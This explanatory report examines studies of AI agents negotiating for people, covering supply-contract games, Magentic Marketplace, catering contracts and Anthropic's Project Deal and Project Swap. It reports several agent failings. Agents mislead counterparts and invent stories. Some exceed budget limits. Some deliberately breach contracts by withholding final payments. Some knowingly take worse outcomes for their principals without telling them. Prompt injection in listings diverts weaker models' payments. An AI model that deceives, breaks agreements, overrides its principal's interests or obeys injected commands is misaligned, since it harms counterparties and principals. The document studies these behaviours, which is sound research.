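They also point out limits to controlling an agent this way. Raising warmth from 60 to 70 may not change the agent's behaviour as much as raising it from 70 to 80, and may have a different effect in another kind of negotiation. The same numbers may also produce different behaviour in another model, so a principal would have to retest a working prompt after a model update.

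## How agents bargain when the instruction leaves the strategy open

The people who wrote prompts for the Camry market and the negotiation competition thought about how their agents should bargain, but many users will write a single line and leave the strategy to the model. To measure how much those users lose, researchers can simulate deals and set the payoffs themselves.

Adding a sentence to the instruction can help show whether a loss comes from a default preference or a lack of skill. If the loss disappears, a default preference is the more likely cause, because an extra sentence can override a preference but can't make a weak model better at calculating.

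### What a perfect bargainer would do

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a supply contract. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40). For up to ten rounds, the two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. Both get nothing if they fail to agree.

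With high demand, the best order is 80 units. Because demand sometimes falls short of 80, the buyer sells only about 76 on average. Those sales bring in about $4,560 and production costs $2,400, which leaves a surplus of about $2,160 to divide. With low demand, the surplus is about $960.

Each side also has a discount factor, as in the job search. At 0.9, a deal loses 10% of its value with each round of delay, and at 0.4 it loses 60%. The prompts gave each agent both discount factors and the profit formulas, but no instructions on how to bargain.

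Liang and Xu compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy, given its beliefs about the other side, and both sides revise their beliefs correctly after each offer. How this divides the surplus depends mostly on patience, and the calculation is short if both sides know the demand and there is no limit on rounds. Let x be the buyer's share when she makes the offer, and y the seller's share when he makes it. A seller who refuses can make his own offer a round later, which is worth δ_S·y to him now. The buyer has no reason to offer more than that, and the same holds with the roles reversed, so

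1 − x = δ_S·y and 1 − y = δ_B·x, which gives x = (1 − δ_S)/(1 − δ_B·δ_S).

An impatient buyer with a δ of 0.4 who faces a seller with a δ of 0.9 gets 0.1/0.64, or about 16%, if she makes the first offer and about 6% if the seller does. Under the full benchmark, which allows for the buyer's private knowledge of demand, she gets about 13% on average, compared with about 91% if she is the patient one.

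Perfect bargainers would also reach a deal quickly, in 1.25 rounds on average. When the buyer goes first, the seller accepts the first offer. When the seller goes first, it makes an offer aimed at a high-demand buyer. A high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer rejects the offer and makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in round two.

### Readiness to agree

Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, of which the strongest were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, but took 2.98 rounds on average. After subtracting the stated cost of delay, they kept only 66% of the surplus, compared with 96% for the benchmark. A round between two agents takes seconds, so a principal incurs this loss only if waiting that long costs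 them money.

The delay looks more like a lack of skill than a preference for haggling. Sellers who went first proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between high and low demand, which suits neither kind of buyer. The agents did respond to discounting, since negotiations between equally patient agents lengthened from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds when the researchers removed it from the prompt.

A profitable contract is always possible here, and a perfect bargainer would always find one, so a high rate of agreement isn't a fault. But it is a poor measure of how well an agent bargains. In *TERMS Bench*, a test of 13 agents, the leading models closed nearly every deal but differed in how much of the surplus they won.

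In *Talking terms*, Kirshner, Pan and Wu compared agents with people, using a design based on a 2021 experiment by Andrew Davis and Kyle Hyndman in which retailers and suppliers negotiated a price and an order quantity under uncertain demand. The agents used simple rules of thumb, as people do, but reached agreement more readily. This raised the two sides' combined profit but could also make the split less equal than it was between people.

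A later article, *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behavior* (Kirshner, Pan and colleagues, 2026), attributes this to a "myopic view that any agreement is better than no agreement". It also suggests, as Araujo and Uhlig do, that training on human ratings may contribute. Any profitable agreement is better than none, so the mistake is accepting one when a better one is still possible. An agent might do this because it values agreement itself or because it can't tell that a better deal is available. The comparison with people doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it predates the newest models.

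Agreement is more clearly a failure when it leaves someone worse off than no deal. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in negotiations between a customer and a caterer. The two sides negotiated an 11-week contract in ordinary language, covering dishes, prices and a payment schedule. They agreed in 159 of 162 negotiations, but in about 15% of the contracts at least one side could expect to do worse than with no deal.

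These bad contracts were most common where ingredient prices, deliveries and spoilage were hardest to predict. In one such setting, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple program that starts with high demands and lowers them as the deadline approaches could find mutually beneficial contracts there. When the researchers told the agents to include fallback terms, such as a lower payment for an incomplete delivery, they did, but the contracts became hardly any more reliable. This suggests that even these recent models lacked the skill to value risky contracts.

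### Taking the first offer

A shopping agent can also settle too readily by never considering a second offer. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants and contractors. Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating. The customer's utility was

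U = V × F − P,

where P is the price and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. V, the value of a suitable purchase, was twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, the right restaurant at $18 is worth $22 to the customer, while a cheaper one at $15 without the outdoor seating loses her $15.

The agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first. GPT-4.1 spread its choices most widely, but it still chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third only 13%. A restaurant could therefore gain more by replying faster than by offering better food or lower prices.

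The prompt asked for the lowest price among businesses that met every requirement but didn't specify how many offers the agent should wait for. The agents seem to stop at the first acceptable offer by default, even though the customer gained nothing from speed. That default would suit someone ordering a meal better than someone hiring a contractor for a new kitchen. An instruction to collect three offers before paying might fix this, but Bansal and colleagues don't report testing one.

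When the list of search results grew from three businesses to 100, the customers' total utility fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses clutter the agent's context and make a bad early proposal more likely.

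The agents did much better when the search returned only the three best-matching businesses, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then came close to the best possible result. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may handle long lists better.

### Concession

In the supply-chain game, the agents' concessions moved the split closer to even. An impatient buyer should have received 13% of the surplus but got 40%, and a patient buyer should have received 91% but got 71%. The patient side's agent therefore gave the other side between 20 and 27 percentage points of the surplus.

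This may be the same habit of fairness seen in the sharing games, or the agents may not have understood how much their patience was worth. The models' reasoning points to both explanations. GPT-5.2 often reasoned about fair splits and covering costs, while Gemini 3 Pro discussed patience directly and opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus. The prompts already gave the agents their profit formulas, so reminding them that profit matters probably wouldn't be enough.

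Agents can split more evenly than theory predicts but less evenly than people do, so the pull towards an even split is consistent with the less equal division in *Talking terms*. Liang and Xu compared agents with an equilibrium that is often very lopsided, while Kirshner and colleagues compared them with people.

The averages also hide large differences between models. The table shows the shares for the three strongest, in percent of the surplus:

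| Model | Buyer's share when both sides use this model | Own share when buying from the other two | Own share when selling to the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 67 | 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 38 | 55 | 43 |
| Qwen3-Max | 91 | 60 | 27 |

The columns for other opponents show that Qwen3-Max is mostly a weak seller, though a firm that tested it only against itself might mistake it for an excellent buyer. As a seller, it tended to respond passively, adding a margin to its costs rather than basing its price on what the buyer could afford. The prompt left the strategy open, so adding a sentence about opening with a high price might help a lot.

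Among one company's models, the stronger ones conceded less. As a seller, GPT-5.2 held out longer against GPT-5 mini than GPT-5 mini did against GPT-5.2, and earned $931 compared with $680. The differences between companies' models remained when the researchers allowed only numerical offers, so they don't depend on persuasive language.

Liang and Xu varied the discount factor (δ) stated in the instruction, which doesn't have to match the principal's real cost of waiting. When the seller's true δ was 0.7, meaning each round of delay cost her 30%, seven of the nine models earned more if the prompt stated 0.9. Understating patience sometimes helped buyers. With a true δ of 0.9, GPT-4o mini gained about $278 per negotiation when its prompt stated 0.7 instead.

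These results would be hard to apply outside the experiment. Both agents saw the stated numbers, so a claim of patience may have worked partly by discouraging the opponent, who wouldn't normally see the principal's instruction. Liang and Xu call stated patience the strongest driver of the split because it accounts for 90% of the variation that their design factors explain, but those factors explain only about 15% of the total variation.

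In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied concessions in consumer sales by having nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had instructions to get the lowest possible price within a budget, which ranged from 20% above retail to 20% below wholesale.

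OpenAI's o3 bargained best overall and GPT-3.5 worst. The researchers estimated what a weak agent costs its user by starting from negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 and replacing one copy with GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen 2.5 model. The average price rose by 1% to 2% when the weaker model was the buyer's agent and fell by 7% to 14% when it was the seller's. Homes dominate these averages, so the percentages may not hold for cheaper items such as phones. In a separate test of six sizes of Qwen 2.5, larger versions generally got better prices as both buyer and seller, which suggests that they are more skilled at bargaining.

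The buyers' agents also got smaller discounts when they had larger budgets. The average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points between budget levels. Part of this is unavoidable, since an agent with a budget below the retail price can buy only at a discount. But Zhu and colleagues also found that agents with ample budgets tended to accept a price as soon as it was within the budget, even though the prompt asked for the lowest possible price. The agents seem to have treated the budget as a target. A principal could avoid this by stating a lower budget than she has, but she would risk losing a deal she would have wanted.

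### Disclosure and honesty

A budget does even more harm if the agent reveals it. Zhu and colleagues told buyers' agents not to do so unless necessary, but many gave the figure when the seller asked. Some sellers then demanded more than the retail price, and the buyers' agents paid it. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid in this way, but all the weaker models sometimes did. The phrase "unless necessary" left some room for interpretation about disclosure, but accepting a price above retail without objection probably shows a lack of skill.

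The owner of the used car faces a similar risk if she tells her agent about her loan, because a buyer who learns of it can guess the lowest price she would accept.

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested what agents do with private information. In the main experiments, a buyer and a seller bargained over groceries for up to six rounds. In each round, they simultaneously sent each other a message and a price. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint between the two prices. Each agent had a limit beyond which it would lose money. Sometimes one agent knew both limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range of possible limits for its opponent.

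Theory predicts that the informed side will get most of the surplus. With all five models, the uninformed side got most of it:

| Model | Uninformed buyer's share (%) | Uninformed seller's share (%) | Honesty of informed seller | Honesty of informed buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70 | 68 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69 | 64 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66 | 62 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
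| GPT-5.5 | 59 | 67 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Qwen 3.5 (9B) | 58 | 64 | 1.25 | 1.23 |

The opening offers explain much of this. Suppose a seller of rice knows only that the buyer's limit is between $2.10 and $3.00. The seller opens near $3.00, even if the buyer can pay at most $2.40. The buyer can't accept that price, but the high opening works like a commitment to a hard line, and the buyer concedes. Uninformed agents opened beyond their opponent's limit about two thirds of the time, compared with about 6% when both sides knew both limits. Informed agents who faced an uninformed opponent made even softer opening offers and conceded more.

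The informed agents knew enough to hold out for a better price but failed to do so, which looks like a lack of bargaining skill, though a default towards settling could produce the same pattern. A principal might even do better by not telling her agent what the other side would accept. But each model bargained only with a copy of itself, and a tougher opponent might not concede to an unrealistic opening offer.

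The honesty scores in the table come from GPT-5.2, which rated each informed agent from 0 to 4. A 0 means outright lies, a 1 means misleading but technically true claims, and a 2 means keeping quiet without misleading. All the averages are close to 1. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that could have gone down to $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. A second judge, GLM 5.2, gave a score of 0 more often but also rated Opus 4.7 the least honest overall.

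The prompts set out the agents' roles, limits and bargaining rules but left honesty open, and these models seem to respond by misleading the other side. Doing so didn't help, since the side that misled still got less than half. When the researchers let two GPT-5.2 agents exchange only prices, without messages, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half, so the informed seller did better.

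Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its own profit. It became a stronger bargainer in the role it trained for and less honest, although the reward didn't depend on honesty. With one training method, the seller became so aggressive that untrained buyers paid more than their limit on average. When the same trained model played both sides, it closed fewer deals and lost up to 14% of the surplus. The loss of honesty also appeared with more expensive goods, but the researchers didn't train larger models.

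A principal can also mislead her own agent. In *Talking terms*, suppliers did better when their agents believed that costs were higher than they were. Such an agent can demand a high price without bluffing because it doesn't know the cost figure is false. The retailers lost money, and so did the two sides combined.

Agents seem to become less gullible towards strangers as models improve. In *Magentic Marketplace*, some restaurants advertised fake awards or used prompt injection in their descriptions. The hidden commands often made GPT-4o and two small open models send every payment to the dishonest restaurant, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. As in the negotiation competition, obeying such commands shows a lack of skill.

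### Budgets and other limits

Some limits leave nothing to interpretation. Zhu and colleagues told buyers' agents to accept a deal only if it was within budget and sellers' agents never to go below the wholesale cost. The models broke these limits at very different rates:

| Model | Purchases over budget (%) | Sales below cost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
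| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| o3 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| o4-mini | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 11.8 | 7.9 |

Agents overspent only when the budget was below the retail price. Some of these budgets were so low that no acceptable deal existed and the agent should have walked away. In that situation, some agents, especially Qwen 2.5 (7B), stayed within budget but kept haggling until the 30-round limit. An agent that goes over budget 3% of the time is less safe than it may sound, because the overspending falls on people with tight budgets, who can least afford it.

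Liang and Xu included a similar rule, telling agents to reject any contract that would lose money. The weakest group, made up of older and smaller models, still agreed to such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. In the weakest group, GPT-4o mini accepted losing contracts in 36% of its negotiations and Qwen 2.5 (14B) in 20%. Both answer without reasoning first. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the third model in that group, can reason before answering and accepted losing contracts in only 2.9%.

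Most of the errors came from buyers who overestimated their revenue. Suppose a buyer orders 80 units and expects to sell them all at the $60 retail price, for $4,800 in revenue. A payment of $4,700 then looks profitable, but the buyer will sell only about 76 units on average, so the contract loses about $140. The prompt already included a sentence that should have prevented this error, so repeating that sentence wouldn't help, but a better model or an automatic profit check would.

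### Keeping the agreement

Most bargaining experiments end when the two sides agree, so they don't test whether the sides keep to the contract until the last payment. Sajja and Zimmermann also tested this, using 180 ready-made catering contracts. They paired Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol with a program that kept its side of the contract for as long as the agent did.

The agents broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and the role. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment once the caterer had delivered all the food. As caterers, Opus 5 broke the contract first in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. One Opus 5 caterer stopped delivering when the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients.

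The agents broke easy contracts about as often as difficult ones, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the caterers' as deliberate. GPT-5.6 Sol's customers also gained from breaking the contract, with an average utility of 366, compared with 344 for a program that kept to the contract whenever the caterer did.

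This behavior largely followed from the prompt, which told the customer's agent to choose how much it wished to pay and to maximize its private utility, in a game without courts, reputations or future orders. An agent that took those words literally had no reason to make the last payment. Most people who write "get me the most for my money" would be appalled if their agent cheated the caterer, but they would probably never think to forbid it. A human agent would know that the instruction has limits, as in the earlier example of the forged service history.

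When the prompt told the agents not to break the contract first, or described incentives such as repeated dealings with the same partner, the breach rate fell sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The agents' utility fell too. As caterers they did considerably worse than the program that kept its contracts, so they may lack some of the skill needed to honour a contract profitably. As customers they did about as well as the program, and most of what their principals lost was money they owed.

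## Agents trading real goods for real people

In a simulated negotiation, the researchers decide what each deal is worth to each side. When people sell their own belongings, nobody knows those values exactly, and an agent can rely only on what the person it represents has told it. For a week in December 2025, Anthropic had agents buy and sell its employees' possessions on their behalf. It published the results in April 2026 as *Project Deal*.

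### A week of trading at the office

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco volunteered. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into each agent's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before it starts work. Each agent had $100 to spend. Afterwards, each participant received a gift card for $100 plus the proceeds of any sales, minus the cost of any purchases.

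The agents traded on Slack, a workplace messaging service, taking turns in random order. On each turn, an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents couldn't consult the people they represented, and no person approved the deals. Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should work this way outside an experiment.

Four copies of the market ran at once. In markets A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In B and C, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants learned that A was the real market only after they had taken a survey. Agents in A had closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The participants then met and handed over the goods.

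One participant had asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. In an all-Opus market, the agent advertised for a bike and mentioned that it had up to $100 to spend. A colleague's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair for about $75. His agent countered with $55, and they agreed on $65, halfway between the two offers. Agents in the simulations also tended to reveal their budgets and drift towards the middle. Revealing the budget probably cost little here, since every participant had the same $100.

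Some agents also made things up. One that was arranging a day out with a colleague's dog said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. The outing went ahead and the invention did no harm, but a principal whose agent invented a similar story while selling a car would be responsible for explaining it to the buyer.

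### What the stronger model was worth

Anthropic assigned the models at random in markets B and C, so it could compare how the same person fared with each of them. Participants closed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. To compare prices, the researchers took all 782 deals from the four markets and estimated

price = item + market + b × (seller has Opus) + c × (buyer has Opus) + error.

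The first term is a separate number for every item, so the estimate compares prices for the same item under different models. The estimate for b was $2.68, which means a seller got that much more with Opus than with Haiku. The estimate for c was −$2.45, which means a buyer paid that much less with Opus. Each effect is more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20.

Some individual items show much larger differences. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 because several agents bid the price up. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. Haiku also sold the folding bike for $38 to the same buyer who paid $65 when Opus represented the seller. Both models worked from the same interview, so the lower asking price for the ruby came from Haiku. It may have lacked the skill to judge what buyers would pay, or it may ask modest prices by default. Adding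 an instruction to open high would help distinguish these explanations.

If both sides have Opus, the two effects nearly cancel, and the formula gives a price only 23 cents higher than if both have Haiku. Most of the benefit of a stronger agent in a price negotiation therefore depends on the other side having a weaker one.

Some of the extra deals may also have replaced deals that other people would have made. Market A, where everyone had Opus, closed 186 deals, while the other three markets averaged 199. The comparison is rough because one of those three was also all-Opus, but there is no sign in it that giving everyone a better agent increases trade. More deals aren't always better for the principal, either. Someone clearing out a closet wants as many sales as possible, but a buyer may be unhappy to end up with two more things than she would have chosen herself.

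Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in the price estimates. It assigned the models at random, but the agents chose whom to trade with. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, which also helps a seller but is a different skill from haggling, the estimates may overstate its advantage in haggling over a given deal. The raw averages are even harder to interpret. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, probably because the two groups of deals involved different items.

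Unequal access to good agents could therefore move money between people without creating much. Vaccaro, who led the study of the negotiation competition, thinks agents could either reduce or increase inequality, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the Financial Times. Capable agents could bargain expertly for people who have no time to learn how and can't afford to hire anyone. But if the best agents go mainly to people with the most resources, they could widen the gap in bargaining power.

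### Whether people notice poor representation

Before the participants knew which market was real, Anthropic showed them their results from all four markets and asked them to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. On another seven-point scale, participants were 0.2 points more satisfied with Opus's deals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

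Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings are poor evidence for this, because a deal can be fair without being the best an agent could have got. Someone who would have sold the folding bike for $30 might consider both $38 and $65 fair. If one end of the scale meant that the deal favored the buyer and the other that it favored the seller, an agent that did badly in both roles could also average exactly 4, because its low-priced sales would offset its overpriced purchases.

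The survey also asked participants to rank the four bundles of things their agents had bought and sold. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 the Haiku bundle. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 35% of the time.

With only 28 people, however, the test could easily have missed a real preference. A split of at least 20 to 8 was needed to meet the usual standard of significance, meaning a result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. Even if 70% of all participants like these preferred their Opus bundle, a sample of 28 would reach that split only about half the time. The ranking is therefore consistent with both Anthropic's conclusion and a moderate preference for the stronger model.

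People may also have had less to notice than the prices suggest. Participants averaged between five and six deals per market, so worse prices on all of them would add up to about $14. A person could reasonably prefer a bundle that cost $14 more because it contained a book she had wanted for years. She wouldn't have overlooked a loss, because her ranking is a better measure than the price of what the bundle was worth to her.

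A poor deal would be harder to notice outside the experiment. The participants could see that the same bike had sold for $65 in one market and $38 in another, while an ordinary seller sees only one price. The owner of a Camry can look up what similar cars sell for, but a handmade painting of a jack-o'-lantern, one of the items in the market, has no such reference price.

Anthropic asked participants whether they would pay for a service like this, and 46% said yes. They were volunteers from an AI company who had received $100 to take part, so the general public may be less keen. People may also value the time an agent saves them even when it gets a poor price, and they can judge the time saved much more easily than the price.

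### Tough instructions with little visible effect

The interviews also recorded how people wanted their agents to behave. One participant asked for an agent that would negotiate hard and make lowball offers. Another wanted his coworkers to see him as "nice and not a haggler" and hoped to help them take up new hobbies. Claude read all the interviews and marked which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. Anthropic compared those participants' results with everyone else's.

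The table lists these differences next to the effects of the model. The figure in brackets is the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.

| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points (0.057) | +5.2 points (0.43) |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 (0.030) | about +$1 (0.275) |
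| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 (0.015) | +$0.56 (0.778) |

Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more. But these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average in their interviews, and accounting for this reduced the difference to about $1. Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions, and notes that this is somewhat in tension with *Agentic Interactions*, in which the playbook's author had a large effect on the Camry's price.

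Adjusting for asking prices is reasonable if aggressive sellers asked for more only because they owned better things. But the asking price is also part of a seller's instructions to her agent, so if some of these sellers asked for more because they were tough bargainers, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. Because the items all differed, the data can't show how much of the $26 came from the goods and how much from the way people bargained.

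The estimates for instructions are also imprecise. A p-value of 0.778 for an effect of $0.56 implies a standard error of about $2, so the data are compatible with aggressive buyers paying anywhere from $3.30 less to $4.50 more. A saving of $3.30 would be larger than the benefit of having Opus. The effect of the model was easier to study than the effect of instructions, because the same person could have Opus in one market and Haiku in another but kept the same instructions in all four markets. Comparing instructions therefore meant comparing different people with different belongings, and there were only 69 people.

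The two experiments also measured different things about the instructions. The 73% of variation due to the authors in the Camry market reflects everything they wrote, whereas Anthropic tested only whether the instructions were aggressive. A person who gave her agent an excellent plan in a friendly tone would count as not aggressive, along with someone who gave it no plan. The Camry market also used only one AI model. If half the authors had used a much weaker one, their share of the variation would probably have been smaller.

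Who wrote the instructions matters too. The Camry participants wrote their own playbooks, so the quality of each playbook depended on the participant's writing skill. In Project Deal, Claude asked everyone about the same topics and followed up on unclear answers, and Anthropic turned the result into a prompt. For example, when the cowboy's principal described the style he wanted, Claude asked how dramatic it should be. This process probably reduced many of the differences in wording that could have affected a negotiation. If so, the weak effect of instructions is partly good news, because people who are bad at writing prompts may lose less when their prompts are written from an interview.

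The goods in Project Deal also left less room for strategy. A Camry buyer and seller had $4,000 to divide and nobody else to deal with during the negotiation. In the office market, half the items sold for $12 or less, and a seller could turn to another colleague's agent if one buyer offered too little. When the highest and lowest acceptable prices are so close, even excellent tactics can't change the price by much. The stakes for participants were higher in Project Deal, though, since a participant in the Camry market could earn at most $4 from the surplus.

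The office was also an unusual place to haggle. The participant who wanted to seem nice wouldn't have seen it as a loss if his agent sold a craft kit cheaply to a coworker. For people like him, a lower price can be a sign that the agent followed the instruction well.

An experiment comparing the two influences would have to vary both in the same market. The same people could write their own instructions and also be interviewed. Each resulting prompt could then run on several models, against the same opponents and over goods with known values. Running every combination many times would show how much of the variation comes from each of three sources: the author, the model, and particular pairings of prompt and model, such as a long playbook that only a strong model can follow.

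If Anthropic repeated Project Deal with the same design, it would need about five times as much data, or roughly 350 participants, to have an 80% chance of detecting a $2.45 saving from aggressive instructions. It could use far fewer participants by assigning the instructions at random and having each person's agent try several of them.

### The second snowboard

When the participants brought their goods to the exchange, one found that his agent had bought him exactly the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic was impressed that the model had learned his taste so accurately from such a short interview, although it admits that a person probably wouldn't have bought it.

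The agent was right that he liked snowboarding but missed that he didn't need another snowboard. A snowboard may be worth $80 to someone who loves snowboarding and has none, but almost nothing to him once he has one. The interview covered what people wanted to buy and sell, so he had little reason to mention a snowboard he planned to keep.

Under the earlier division of the loss, this looks like a cost of silence. A more skilled bargainer might have got the second snowboard for less, but the man the agent represented still wouldn't have needed it. Telling the agent to be tougher wouldn't have helped either. Asking him one question before the purchase would have helped, but agents in Project Deal couldn't do that once trading began.

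The mistake also shows that the number of deals is a poor measure of how well an agent serves its principal. The snowboard purchase counts as one of the 186 deals, and if the price was low, the purchase makes the agent look like a good buyer.

One participant deliberately left the choice to her agent, telling it to buy itself a gift for under $5. It offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, which Anthropic now keeps in the office. The choice could not conflict with her preferences, because she wanted whatever the model would pick.

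### A book for everyone

Anthropic's next experiment, described in *Project Swap* (2026), measured how much an agent learns from a short conversation. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books, haggled and made deals on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to get a summer read they would enjoy.

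Each participant also ranked ten books. This gave the researchers a measure of what people wanted that didn't depend on what their agents did, which they had lacked in Project Deal. They compared each person's ranking with the one the agent produced after the chat, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 61% of pairs of books.

Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. Ten books form 45 pairs, and the typical agent ordered about 27 of them correctly, but guessing would get 22 or 23 right. An agent that knew the right order for 22% of the pairs and guessed the rest would do equally well.

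The percentage gives every error equal weight, although mixing up someone's first and tenth choices could leave her with a book she'll never open, while mixing up her fifth and sixth does little harm. The rankings are also stated preferences, and people may rank a serious history first but then spend the holiday reading a thriller.

The agents traded well with what they knew, and Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortcomings to what they didn't know about their principals, more than to how they traded. The snowboard was a single anecdote, but this finding suggests that its cause was common. A tougher or cleverer agent is of limited use if it guesses wrong about what its principal wants, such as their taste in books.

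The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than the comparison in Project Deal, because the researchers could change the instructions while keeping the people and books the same. But the result applies only to the instructions they chose. The range of instructions that hundreds of people would write could have a larger effect, as it did in the Camry market.

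凤凰网 reports that agents told to be hard and unsparing got slightly better results, but it doesn't say how much better. This doesn't contradict Project Deal, where the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

According to the same report, some of the more cooperative agents sometimes deliberately accepted books lower in their principals' rankings so that every agent in the market could bring one home. Suppose an agent can get its principal's second choice, but doing so would leave another participant with nothing. If the agent takes her fifth choice instead, both people get a book, but the principal doesn't know that her agent gave up one she preferred.

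Many of the concessions in the simulated negotiations could have come from a lack of skill. But an agent that knowingly takes a worse book so that a stranger gets a book has chosen whose interests count. If the agent's stated reason is the real one, that choice is closer to a default preference than those concessions are.

It is less clear that the agents went against what their principals had told them. 凤凰网 writes that employees gave their agents a ranked list of books before the trading, whereas Anthropic describes the rankings as a way to score the agents. An agent that had the list should have matched far more than 61% of the pairs, so the agents probably had to rely on the chat, at least for the ranking that Anthropic scored. If so, an agent that took a lower-ranked book may have misjudged how much it was giving up.

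The more cooperative agents may also have been told to cooperate, but 凤凰网 doesn't specify whether they were. Even without such an instruction, an agent that knew the purpose of the exchange could reasonably have concluded that nobody should leave empty-handed, which was the organizer's goal. An individual participant might have shared that goal or might just have wanted the best book, and the agent had to decide how much weight to give the organizer and the participant. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since asked law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the other side.

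The rankings don't show whether the concessions did more good than harm. They record that a participant preferred her second choice to her fifth, but not by how much, and they can't be used to compare her disappointment with the other person's pleasure. Many people would happily give up a slightly better book so that a colleague gets one. They might feel differently if the agent made the same concession to a stranger while selling their car.

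## Lending decisions

An agent that assesses loan applications acts for the lender, but its choices also affect the applicants, who have no say in its instructions. An instruction to "approve creditworthy applicants" leaves open most of what a lender has to decide, though it sounds more precise than "get a good price".

### What "creditworthy" leaves open

No applicant is certain to repay, so the bank has to decide how high a chance of default it will tolerate. The word "creditworthy" implies a limit but doesn't give a number.

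The bank also has to decide how much interest to charge for risk. Suppose the lender loses 60% of the loan when a borrower defaults. If p is the chance of default, the lender breaks even on average at an interest rate of 60p/(1 − p) percent, which is 6.7% when p is 10% and 15% when p is 20%. An applicant who is a bad risk at 12% interest may therefore be a good one at 16%, as long as the higher payments don't make her more likely to default. The instruction doesn't specify whether the agent should refuse her or charge her more.

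Lenders also weigh growth against losses differently. A new lender that wants customers may accept loans that barely break even, and a bank short of capital may turn away profitable ones, yet both would call the applicants they accept creditworthy.

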